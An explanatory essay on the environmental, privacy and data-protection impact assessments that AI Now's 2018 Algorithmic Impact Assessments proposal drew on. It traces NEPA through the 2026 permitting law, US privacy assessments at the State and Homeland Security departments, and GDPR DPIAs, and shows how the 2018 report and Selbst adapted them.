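# The precedents behind AI Now's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessments: environmental, privacy and data-protection assessments

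## Environmental impact statements, from 1970 to 2026

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. It proposed a process for government agencies adopting automated decision systems, meaning software that, with its data and its human users, makes or informs an agency's decisions. In an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), each agency would disclose a system before acquiring it, assess its likely effects on the people subject to it, take public comments, let outside researchers examine it, and give people a way to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* says that AIAs "draw directly" on older kinds of assessment, which already existed for the environment, human rights, privacy and the protection of personal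 data.

An impact assessment is a written study of the likely effects of a proposed action, made before the decision to go ahead. Plans are easy to change at that stage, but once an agency has signed contracts or poured concrete, most of the alternatives are gone. The schemes otherwise vary a good deal, but *Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, lists ten components common to all of them, including the event that triggers an assessment, the people who carry it out, the public's access to it, and redress for harm. Two of the schemes behind the 2018 proposal concern personal information. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to make a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they build or buy systems that hold such information. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA)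 before high-risk processing of personal data. The oldest scheme is the environmental impact statement (EIS), which Congress created in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970.

### From proposal to decision

NEPA binds only federal agencies, but it applies to private pipelines and state highways because such projects usually need a federal permit, federal land or federal money. An agency must write an EIS for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", so it has to decide early whether an action's effects are likely to be significant.

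Most proposed actions have no significant environmental effects and need only a lighter review. For routine actions, such as resurfacing a road, an agency can adopt a categorical exclusion, which is a decision in advance that the whole category normally has no significant effect. The agency then checks each case only for unusual circumstances. Where it is unclear whether the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study to determine this. The study ends in either a formal finding that the effects are not significant or a decision to prepare a full EIS.

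A full EIS starts with a public notice of intent. The agency then asks other agencies and the public which effects and alternatives it should study, a stage called scoping. Its staff, or often a consultant, write a draft. The agency publishes the draft and sets a comment period during which anyone can respond. It must answer the comments in the final statement, either by changing the analysis or by explaining why it has not. After a further wait, it issues a record of decision, in which it states what it chose, what else it considered, and what it will do to limit the damage.

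The Act itself fixes the contents. In the wording of 1970, the responsible official had to provide a "detailed statement" on:

1. the environmental impact of the proposed action;
2. any adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
3. alternatives to the proposed action;
4. the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
5. any irreversible commitment of resources.

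The third item, the alternatives, is the most important. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees how agencies carry out NEPA, called it the heart of the statement in its 1978 rules. Because the agency must compare its proposal with other options, including doing nothing, it has to explain in public why it prefers a more harmful course when it does. A study of the proposal alone could only report how much harm it would do. The weakness is that the agency also writes the statement of purpose against which it judges the alternatives. If the purpose is a four-lane road between two towns, a railway is not an alternative. In 2023 Congress limited the duty to a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need.

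Congress wrote only a few lines in the 1970 Act about a detailed statement, and CEQ supplied most of the procedure around it.

| Step | In the 1970 Act | In CEQ's 1978 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement for major actions with significant effects | Yes | Definitions of the key terms |
| Categorical exclusions and environmental assessments | No | Yes (Congress added both to the Act in 2023) |
| Scoping | No | Yes |
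| Comments from other expert agencies | Yes | Detailed procedure |
| Draft for public comment | No, only a right to see the statement | Yes, for at least 45 days |
| Written answers to comments | No | Yes |
| Statement travels with the proposal through the agency's own review | Yes | Detailed procedure |
| 30-day wait, then a record of decision | No | Yes |

The right-hand column turned out to be the fragile one, as the events of 2025 showed.

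### Why agencies came to comply

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008), which looked back at NEPA to help explain why PIAs had worked so unevenly, reports that agencies widely resisted the law in its early years. An agency whose job is to build dams or license reactors has little reason to welcome a duty to write down the case against its own project. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the later change to the courts and to oversight by CEQ, and point out that the text of the Act provided for neither.

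The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to advise the President, but did not explicitly give it power to tell other agencies how to write their impact statements. That power came from executive orders. President Nixon directed CEQ to issue guidelines in 1970, and President Carter directed it to issue binding rules in 1977. NEPA also had no clause on lawsuits, so opponents of a project sued under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on challenging federal agencies, which lets courts review an agency's decision and set it aside or send it back.

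*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* showed what judicial review could do. The commission licensed nuclear power plants, including one under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. Under its NEPA rules, staff prepared an environmental statement to accompany each licence application, but the licensing board could ignore it unless someone raised an environmental objection at the hearing. The rules also excluded most environmental issues from hearings announced before March 1971, more than a year after the Act took effect. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's standards, such as those for water quality, the commission did not independently weigh the effects the standards covered. For plants that already had a construction permit, it postponed any further environmental review until the owner applied to operate.

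In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for carrying out the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act required the environmental statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review, and Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that this would be pointless if officials could pass the statement along unread. Congress had also told agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible", which he read as a strict standard that did not excuse agencies that found compliance inconvenient. A court had to reverse a decision made without a good-faith weighing of environmental costs. But it probably could not overturn the outcome of an honest weighing unless the balance was arbitrary or plainly gave the environment too little weight. The commission rewrote its rules, and the first Calvert Cliffs reactor began commercial operation in 1975.

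The environmental group won its case and the plant was built anyway, which illustrates that NEPA prescribes a process but not an outcome. An agency may publish a statement that predicts serious damage, explain that it thinks the project is worth the damage, and proceed. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

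The duty to prepare a statement put few limits on what an agency finally decided, but it still had an effect, partly because a court could cancel a permit over a defective statement and delay the developer by months or years. To protect their projects, agencies needed statements that could withstand hostile scrutiny, and they needed biologists and hydrologists to write them. Once on staff, these specialists could influence a project before anyone outside the agency had heard of it. In 2008 Bamberger and Mulligan wrote that many people inside and outside the agencies thought NEPA had succeeded in building environmental values into government.

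### What the reviews cost and what they changed

Few NEPA reviews result in a full environmental impact statement. There is no complete count, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported CEQ's estimate that about 95 per cent of reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5 per cent were environmental assessments, and under 1 per cent were full statements.

The small share of projects that need a full statement includes many of the largest, and the process is slow. CEQ looked at 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018 and found that they took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5 years, from the notice of intent to the record of decision. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, although CEQ's rules had set a normal length of fewer than 150 pages since 1978. In 2023 Congress amended the Act to limit statements to 150 pages, or 300 for proposals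 of extraordinary complexity, and to require that they be finished within two years. Appendices do not count towards the page limit, so the total length may fall by less than the limit suggests.

More recent figures come mostly from the debate over lawsuits. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), an article in the energy trade press, collects several. Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, found in July 2025 that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed a full EIS ended up in court. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. It found that agencies won 71 per cent of the challenges to energy projects, but that litigation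 still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Joule Post also cites a White House figure of 4.5 years for the average permitting review of an energy project. That matches CEQ's average for 2010 to 2018, so it may well describe reviews that began before the 2023 deadlines.

None of these figures isolates the delay caused by a lawsuit. Opponents tend to fight large, contentious projects that would probably have moved slowly anyway, and the disputes that reach an appeals court are those that have already lasted a long time. Projects also wait for things other than environmental review. The median power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about four and a half years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. The 71 per cent figure can also be read in two ways. Supporters of reform take it as a sign that most suits delay sound projects without any benefit. It is also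 roughly what one would expect if agencies, knowing that a suit was likely, had learned to write reviews that hold up in court, though in more than a quarter of cases they had not.

Evidence that the reviews changed decisions is harder to find, because a project that an agency moves or drops at the scoping stage leaves no lawsuit and often no statement. James Watkins, Secretary of Energy under the first President Bush, told a House committee in 1992 that he thanked God for NEPA, because there had been heavy pressure to pick a technology for producing tritium, a material for nuclear weapons, and he had come to think that the choice would have been wrong for the country. Reisman and colleagues concede that the EIS has "by no means solved issues of environmental degradation" but credit it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. They rely on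 Bamberger and Mulligan for this, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence, and Bamberger and Mulligan are themselves reporting a widely held opinion. The delays have been measured much better than the benefits. It is hard to believe that fifty years of having to compare alternatives in public had no effect on what agencies proposed, but nobody has measured that effect convincingly.

### The Supreme Court, CEQ and Congress, 2025 and 2026

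The pressures that Bamberger and Mulligan credited have both weakened since 2025. Pressure from the courts weakened first, with the Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court cancelled the approval, in part because the board had not studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the board did not have to study the effects of those separate projects. It told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects a statement covers and in how much depth. It added that a flawed statement is not in itself a reason to cancel an approval unless the agency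 might have decided differently with a better one.

CEQ's oversight ended next. President Trump revoked Carter's executive order in January 2025, and CEQ withdrew its rules that spring and made the removal final in January 2026. Each agency now had to rely on the Act and its own procedures. Steps that existed only in CEQ's rules, such as the 45 days for public comment on a draft, were no longer required government-wide. In October 2026, Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that NEPA had been "dramatically weakened" over three years. In *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026), he found it remarkable that reformers still put weakening it further at the top of their list.

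The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The President signed it on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Some of its NEPA provisions only put into statute what courts had long held. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which the sponsors prepared in November to replace their original bill, says that "Nothing in this Act mandates a particular outcome".

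*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a favourable guide to the Act by Aidan Mackenzie of the Institute for Progress, describes the Act's NEPA provisions as an effort to put public comment into the statute and streamline judicial review. A statutory comment period is worth having now that CEQ's rules are gone. But the sponsors' text also lets an agency disregard any scientific research that appears after it announces a review, even if someone submits the research before comments close. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposed the Act, points this out in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). He notes that for a full EIS, years can pass between the announcement and the end of the comment period.

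The Act also makes full reviews rarer and faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, describes a longer list of actions that do not count as major, permission to combine categorical exclusions, and the use of equivalent state or tribal reviews to replace federal ones. Agencies have 180 days, until 1 June 2027, to rewrite their procedures. Applicants can go to court to enforce the deadlines within a review. One penalty for missing them, according to Bookbinder (2026) in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, is that the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency issues the review. He doubts that the Constitution allows this.

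The largest changes concern judicial review:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they used to have up to six years.
- They can sue only if they submitted comments, and only over an issue that they raised themselves. Previously a plaintiff could rely on a point that anyone had made.
- They must allege "direct harm", a term the bill left undefined.
- A court that finds a review defective can send it back for correction but cannot cancel the project's approval, which stays in effect in the meantime. Nor can it halt work with a preliminary injunction on NEPA grounds alone.
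- Most cases go straight to the federal appeals court for the region where the project is. ENR and EPW Democrats, the minority members of the Senate's energy and environment committees, list exceptions that go to the appeals court in Washington, among them agency regulations and projects under the Natural Gas Act.

The short deadline for filing suit has attracted most of the headlines but probably matters least. Bookbinder thinks 150 days is ample for anyone who has followed a review, since plaintiffs already file as fast as they can. He objects to the remedy. If the worst consequence of a bad statement is an order to improve it while construction continues, he argues, an agency has every incentive to do as little as possible. He imagines a two-page EIS that finds no significant impact from a coal-fired power plant in the middle of an already polluted neighbourhood. *The Bipartisan American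 Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from environmental-law scholars to Senate Democrats, lists the same problem among the bill's worst provisions, under the heading "No Remedy for a Proven Violation".

Bookbinder gives part of the counterargument in a footnote. Courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, because the agency usually reached the same decision after correcting the paperwork, so cancellation mostly added cost and delay. *Seven County* pushed further in that direction. On this view, the new law completes a change that was well under way. Agencies also have professional staff who have done these reviews for decades and will not forget how.

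Much depends on whether good statements came from habit or from fear of losing the permit. Bamberger and Mulligan's history suggests it was fear, at least at first, because agencies resisted until outsiders could impose consequences. If that is right, the EIS that Reisman and colleagues took as a model in 2018 had a means of enforcement that the EIS of 2026 has largely lost. It will be some time before anyone can check this, because the 150-day limit applies to suits filed from 3 December 2026, and the rule that only commenters may sue does not apply to projects whose comment periods had already taken place by then.

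## Privacy and data-protection impact assessments, from 2002 to 2026

CEQ and the courts added most of the features that made the environmental impact statement work, and Congress copied few of them when it adapted the model to personal data. Bamberger and Mulligan describe the privacy impact assessment (PIA) as roughly modelled on NEPA. Like the environmental impact statement, a PIA is a written study made before the decision, but it has no public draft or comment period.

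### What a PIA requires

Section 208 of the E-Government Act requires an agency to conduct a PIA before it develops or buys information technology that handles information in identifiable form, or before it starts a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people. Unlike NEPA, it does not require the harm to be significant. The length of the PIA should match the size of the system, the sensitivity of the data and the harm a leak could do. The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, must review the PIA, and the agency must then publish it if practicable.

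*Privacy Impact Assessments*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists the seven questions in the Act. The agency must state what information it will collect, why, how it will use it, whom it will share it with, what notice or chance to consent people will get, how it will secure the data, and whether it is creating a set of records that the Privacy Act of 1974 covers. An agency could answer all seven without considering whether to build the system.

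The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, went further in its instructions to agencies. Bolten (2003), in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, told them to identify privacy threats while a system was still in development and to record the choices they made as a result of the PIA. For major systems, agencies were to analyse the alternatives, the measures that would reduce the risks of each, and the reasons for the final design. This analysis is the part of the PIA that most resembles an EIS. A checklist was enough for routine databases.

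The official who reviewed a PIA could not be the person who wrote it or the person buying the system. Agencies also had to send their PIAs to OMB with their budget requests, so OMB could in principle refuse to fund a badly designed system. They had to update a PIA when a change created new privacy risks, for example when they merged databases or began adding data bought from commercial brokers.

The PIA requirement has wide exceptions. Bolten excluded national security systems and data about government staff. He also defined an "individual" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so agencies could choose whether to assess systems that held data only on other foreigners. An agency could withhold a PIA if publishing it would raise security concerns or reveal sensitive information, including about law enforcement.

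Nextgov's *Are e-gov act's privacy reviews a hollow demand?* (2003) criticized the reviews because agencies did not have to solicit, wait for or consider public comments. This gap matters most when agencies buy software. The public can comment on formal regulations under general administrative law, but agencies often treat software purchases as an internal management matter. If the PIA appears after the purchase, outsiders have had no chance to object. Drafts were also hard to obtain. In 2006 a federal court refused EPIC's request for draft PIAs on an airline passenger screening system because the drafts predated the agency's decision.

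### Two departments and one radio chip

Bamberger and Mulligan tested what the requirement achieved by comparing two departments that chose forms of radio-frequency identification (RFID) at about the same time. RFID uses a small chip that a device can read from a distance. The State Department wanted to put a chip in every new US passport. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put one in the arrival and departure form that foreign visitors carried, so that its border programme, US-VISIT, could record when they left by land.

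The passport chip would hold the bearer's photograph and the details printed on the data page. Someone with a hidden reader might collect this data without the owner's knowledge, which is called skimming, or detect that a person in a crowd was American. State Department officials were discussing skimming by January 2003, yet the PIA they published was a page and a half long and did not mention RFID, name any privacy risk or describe any testing. In the draft regulation of February 2005, the department rejected encryption because the chip held only what anyone could read on the printed page. But showing a passport to an official does not expose its contents to everyone nearby, as broadcasting them can. The department asked for tests of the chip's vulnerability that month, several months after it had finished the PIA.

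Bamberger and Mulligan's main count puts Homeland Security's PIAs for US-VISIT at 48 single-spaced pages, though elsewhere they give the two documents as 8 and 33 pages. The PIAs described the system's architecture, how data flowed and who could see it, and listed each threat in a chart beside the measure meant to address it. The chip in the form would carry only a number, which was meaningless without access to the department's database. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and the points they raised were incorporated into later PIAs and the system's design. OMB's guidance did not require the department to do the assessments, because most of the people concerned were foreign visitors.

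The passport chip went into use despite its poor assessment. After heavy criticism, the State Department added shielding to the passport cover, a code to lock the chip and encryption of the transmission, and the programme started a year late. The department never reconsidered whether a passport needed a radio chip. Homeland Security, which had assessed its technology well, tested its chips at border crossings, found them unreliable, and abandoned them in February 2007. The month before, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had pointed out the more basic flaw that the chip could show that a form had left the country, but not that the right visitor had left with it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped to expose the border scheme's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the scheme was abandoned because it did not work, and the field tests would have revealed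 much of this anyway.

Both departments had the same legal duty, and neither faced serious pressure from Congress, OMB or the courts. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore look for the explanation inside the departments and find three differences.

The first is independence. The law that established the Department of Homeland Security gave it a privacy officer, the first that Congress had created in a federal agency. As privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly reported directly to the Secretary and kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for over a year after May 2005.

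Expertise also differed. Kelly hired lawyers and technologists with privacy experience. She also placed privacy staff inside operating programmes, including US-VISIT, where they could raise problems while engineers could still fix them.

Finally, with the Secretary's support, Kelly set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts from companies and universities, which met every quarter and questioned officials about particular projects. Officials who know they will have to explain a design to outside experts have a reason to look for its faults first.

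Bamberger and Mulligan rightly call their lessons tentative. All three advantages were present in one department and absent in the other, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered, or whether a new department with no settled habits was easier to influence. Some of the account of Homeland Security comes from an interview with Kelly herself. The arrangement was fragile. After she resigned, the post was vacant for ten months, a successor with less background in privacy took over, and a new Secretary moved authority over policy elsewhere.

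The agencies' own compliance figures suggest how much the success depended on one office at one time. For the fiscal year 2006, agencies told OMB that 16 per cent of the systems that needed a PIA lacked a complete and current one. The share was 76 per cent at Homeland Security, the case study's model department, 63 per cent at the Department of Defense and 50 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency. Some of these self-reported figures make no sense. The State Department claimed to have PIAs for 151 per cent of its covered systems, while half of those it listed on its website were not available there. Even accurate figures would have counted a page-and-a-half PIA on passports the same as the US-VISIT study.

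### Compliance since then

Late PIAs have remained the central problem. In comments to OMB in 2024, EPIC cited GAO's *Federal Agency Privacy Programs* (2022), a survey of 24 large agencies in which only six said that they always began PIAs early enough to affect a system's design. Only half could regularly hold staff to account for late ones. Shortages of resources and staff help to explain the delays. Of the 24 agencies, 21 said they lacked the resources for privacy work and 17 had trouble hiring, while 35 per cent of the posts in Homeland Security's privacy office were vacant. GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series* (2023) reported that OMB and the agencies had not yet carried out 62 of the 2022 report's 64 recommendations, although they had had only a few months to do so.

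Late PIAs can have practical consequences. In its report to Congress on information security in fiscal 2023, the White House (2024) described an incident in a payroll and personnel system run by the Department of the Interior. A developer changed a security setting, which let human resources staff see records of some 147,000 employees of 36 other agencies. Investigators found that nobody had conducted a PIA after recent changes to the system's architecture. A new PIA might not have caught the mistake, but PIAs are partly meant to check who can see which records.

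Some agencies also stretch an old PIA to cover a new system. EPIC reports that for nearly 20 years, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, ran its programme for monitoring immigrants outside detention without a dedicated PIA. The programme came to include GPS ankle monitors and a face-recognition phone app. ICE said an existing PIA for one of its databases covered the programme.

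Courts have done less to enforce the PIA requirement than they did to enforce NEPA. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote in 2008, EPIC had sued to see draft PIAs, but nobody had challenged a PIA itself in court. EPIC has since sued several agencies and counts some successes. For example, after it sued a presidential commission that had asked the states for voter data without making a PIA, the commission suspended the collection and later deleted the data. But EPIC concedes that courts have generally ruled that it lacks standing, the right to bring the case. An environmental group can usually find a member who uses the threatened land, but it is harder to show a court how a missing PIA has harmed someone.

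The newest evidence, from 2025 and 2026, is mostly about Homeland Security and is discouraging. In March 2026, FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* counted the department's active PIAs by filing year and found 24 from 2024, eight from 2025 and none yet from 2026. A partial government shutdown that began in February may partly explain the lack of filings in 2026, but not the drop in 2025. A lack of new systems doesn't explain the drop either, since the department was planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on surveillance technology.

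Two of the missing PIAs concern phone apps that ICE officers use in the street. One of them, Mobile Fortify, identifies people by their faces. Before a PIA, the department fills in a short form called a privacy threshold analysis to determine whether it needs one. In a November 2025 letter from a coalition of groups, EPIC (2025) reported that Mobile Fortify did need a PIA, according to its form. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, ICE published no separate PIA and pointed to one from May 2019 for an enforcement database. According to the threshold form, people could not decline to be photographed, and the government would keep each record for 15 years even if the app found no match.

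The second app, ELITE, comes from the data-analysis company Palantir. The app combines data from government agencies and other sources into dossiers on people ICE might arrest, maps where they are, and gives a "confidence score" for the accuracy of the information. In September, Loftus (2026) found in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government had not published a PIA for ELITE, though the app came as standard on officers' phones. The government may have done a PIA without publishing it, given the exception for law enforcement. But Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the department, told Loftus that ELITE had not gone through the usual checks.

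Outsiders may find it harder to discover such cases in future. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts* summarises Wired's reporting that in December 2025 the department's privacy office, which Kelly once led, ordered staff to mark all future threshold forms as drafts, which would exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. The department reportedly removed several career officials who questioned whether this was legal. CISA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Senior Agency Official for Privacy* (2025), the form on which agencies report their privacy work, still has a section on PIAs.

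### The DPIA in Articles 35 and 36

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, puts a similar duty on companies as well as public bodies. Article 35 requires the "controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. These rights go beyond privacy, so an assessment should also consider whether the processing could, for example, lead to discrimination or discourage people from attending a protest.

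Article 35 names three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

National regulators publish lists of other kinds of processing that require a DPIA. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint body at the time, issued guidelines with nine criteria for identifying high-risk processing, including scoring people, combining datasets, using new technology and processing data about vulnerable people. As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of the nine requires a DPIA.

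The text fixes a minimum of four contents:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks.

The second item goes beyond the seven questions in the American Act because it requires the controller to justify the processing itself. It also partly serves the same purpose as the alternatives in an EIS, since processing is hard to call necessary if a less intrusive method would work. But Article 35 does not require the controller to set out several options and compare them.

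The controller must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. It must also seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate" and as long as this does not compromise commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. This gives the public more than the PIA does, but much less than a comment period. The controller decides whether consultation is appropriate and whom to ask, and does not have to respond to their views. The 2017 guidelines add that controllers should record their reasons if they consult nobody or go against the views they receive.

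Article 36 adds an outside check that the PIA lacks. If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain after the controller has taken reasonable steps to reduce it, the controller must consult the national regulator before processing begins. The regulator has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing. However, the controller assesses the remaining risk itself, so it doesn't have to consult the regulator if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

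A small Swedish case shows how a DPIA can fall short and how a regulator can respond. In autumn 2018 an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, spent three weeks testing face recognition as a way to take attendance. A camera recorded 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. The municipal school board had obtained consent and written a risk assessment, but it did not consult the regulator, which learned of the trial from the media. In August 2019 the regulator fined the board 200,000 kronor, a little under €20,000. It held that consent was not valid because pupils depend on their school. It also found that the board's assessment did not meet Article 35, since it failed to examine the risks to the pupils' rights and freedoms or to explain why using biometrics was proportionate to taking attendance, which a school can do without them. Under Article 36, the board should also have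 consulted the regulator. The fine covered all of these breaches together, so it does not show what the penalty for an inadequate DPIA alone would have been. But the regulator read the assessment and judged its substance, which American courts have hardly ever done with a PIA.

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish DPIAs. The 2017 guidelines confirm this but encourage controllers to consider publishing at least a summary or the conclusions, especially where a public authority's processing affects members of the public. In the United States, publication is the rule but enforcement is weak, whereas a European regulator can punish a poor assessment that the public may never see. Journalists therefore cannot count DPIAs by year as FedScoop counted PIAs, and a fall in the number of assessments like the one at Homeland Security could go unnoticed in a European ministry.

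### What the EU may change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would replace the national lists with one EU-wide list of processing that needs a DPIA and another of processing that does not, and introduce a common template and method for DPIAs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would draft all of these, and the Commission would adopt them. DPIAs would still have the same four required contents, and controllers would still not have to publish them. A template makes it harder to leave out the risks altogether, as the school board did, but also easier to fill in boxes without much thought.

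The Commission's proposal, in the same package, to narrow the definition of personal data could matter more. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the people it relates to. That organisation could then process the information without a DPIA, however much the processing affected those people as a group. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject this change.

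The EU's AI Act of 2024 may bring more openness. It requires public authorities that use certain high-risk AI systems to register them in an EU database, with a summary of the DPIA. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt from supplying the summary. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

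## What the 2018 report took, changed and left out

NEPA and the E-Government Act bind only federal agencies, and the GDPR is European law. But many of the systems that worried Reisman and colleagues belonged to American cities, counties and states, which used them to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, to direct police patrols or to rate teachers. Reisman and colleagues wanted governments to adopt AIAs for four purposes: to tell the public which systems affect it, to give people a real chance to dispute those systems, to make agencies better at judging what they build and buy, and to let outside researchers audit a system for as long as it is in use.

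### The procedure and its sources

An AIA starts before an agency acquires a system, ideally as part of the agency's existing purchasing process. Systems already in use also need an AIA. The agency makes four disclosures in a fixed order.

Under the 2018 report, each agency would begin by publishing its own definition of an automated decision system, even if it thinks it uses no such systems, so that the public can object if the definition leaves too much out. Reisman and colleagues would exclude the spell-checker in an official's word processor but include software that assigns children to schools. They suggest starting from the GDPR's definition of profiling but changing it, because it covers only predictions about individuals and some policing tools predict crime by location. Letting each agency write its own definition is new, as CEQ defined the main terms under NEPA for the whole government.

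Next, the agency discloses each system it has or plans to acquire, along with its purpose, its reach, the internal rules for using it and the timetable. Published PIAs already made similar disclosures about federal databases. Reisman and colleagues also cite the Privacy Act of 1974 and new local ordinances on surveillance.

The third disclosure is a self-assessment, in which the agency examines possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities and explains how it will address them. All three older schemes centre on a similar study, but the AIA covers fairness and due process instead of pollution or data security. Reisman and colleagues warn that assessments often describe the effects on the dominant culture and miss those on everyone else. Their example is the environmental assessment for a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, which did not identify that the road would further segregate a historically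 Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

The fourth disclosure, a plan for external researcher access, has no counterpart in the older schemes. Researchers would get ongoing access soon after the system went into use, for example within six months. If the self-assessment looked inadequate, they could ask for earlier access during the comment period. The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why, and communities could suggest researchers they trusted. The report includes this step because bias often shows only across many cases. Reisman and colleagues note that an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. They also worry that auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers, and suggest that governments pay for it.

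The report takes its comment period from the EIS but loosens the requirements. The agency can take comments on each disclosure separately or on all four together. Reisman and colleagues set no minimum length for the period and do not expressly require written answers to comments.

In the challenge period that follows, anyone who thinks the agency broke the rules or did a poor assessment can go to an oversight body, or to court if the agency refuses to fix the problem. NEPA lawsuits are the obvious precedent, although they developed without a provision for them in the Act, whereas the AIA includes a challenge stage from the start.

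Finally, the agency renews the AIA on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. If nothing significant has changed, a minimal update is enough. PIAs and DPIAs also need revision when risks change, but the organisation decides whether the risks have changed. The AIA's fixed schedule requires the agency to revisit that question in public.

The 2018 report left out two parts of NEPA's procedure. NEPA has lighter reviews for actions with minor effects, but the report calls for an AIA for every system that meets the agency's definition, so an agency that wants less work has a reason to write a narrow definition. The report also doesn't require the agency to issue a record of decision at the end.

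### Selbst's proposal and the surveillance ordinances

Reisman and colleagues were not the first to apply the EIS to algorithms, and they present the AIA as a complement to recent work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police departments that want software to predict crime. He took the six requirements in CEQ's rule on alternatives and found that five would transfer directly. A department would have to:

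- evaluate all reasonable alternatives, measuring how effective each is and how unequally it affects different racial groups;
- describe each in enough detail for readers to compare them;
- include the option of adopting nothing;
- name its preferred option in the draft;
- include ways of reducing the harm.

The sixth, on alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, would rarely matter to the police but could matter elsewhere, for instance if another agency held data that would make a system less discriminatory.

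Selbst kept the EIS's two rounds of public comment, one on what to study and one on the draft. He expected lawsuits over skimpy statements and considered the threat of them necessary because some departments would resist. He answered the objection that small departments could not afford the work by saying that the cost was partly intentional, since police were adopting technology without much thought because it was cheap. He was also willing to let a department skip the full statement if standard tests showed that its software had no significant disparate impact.

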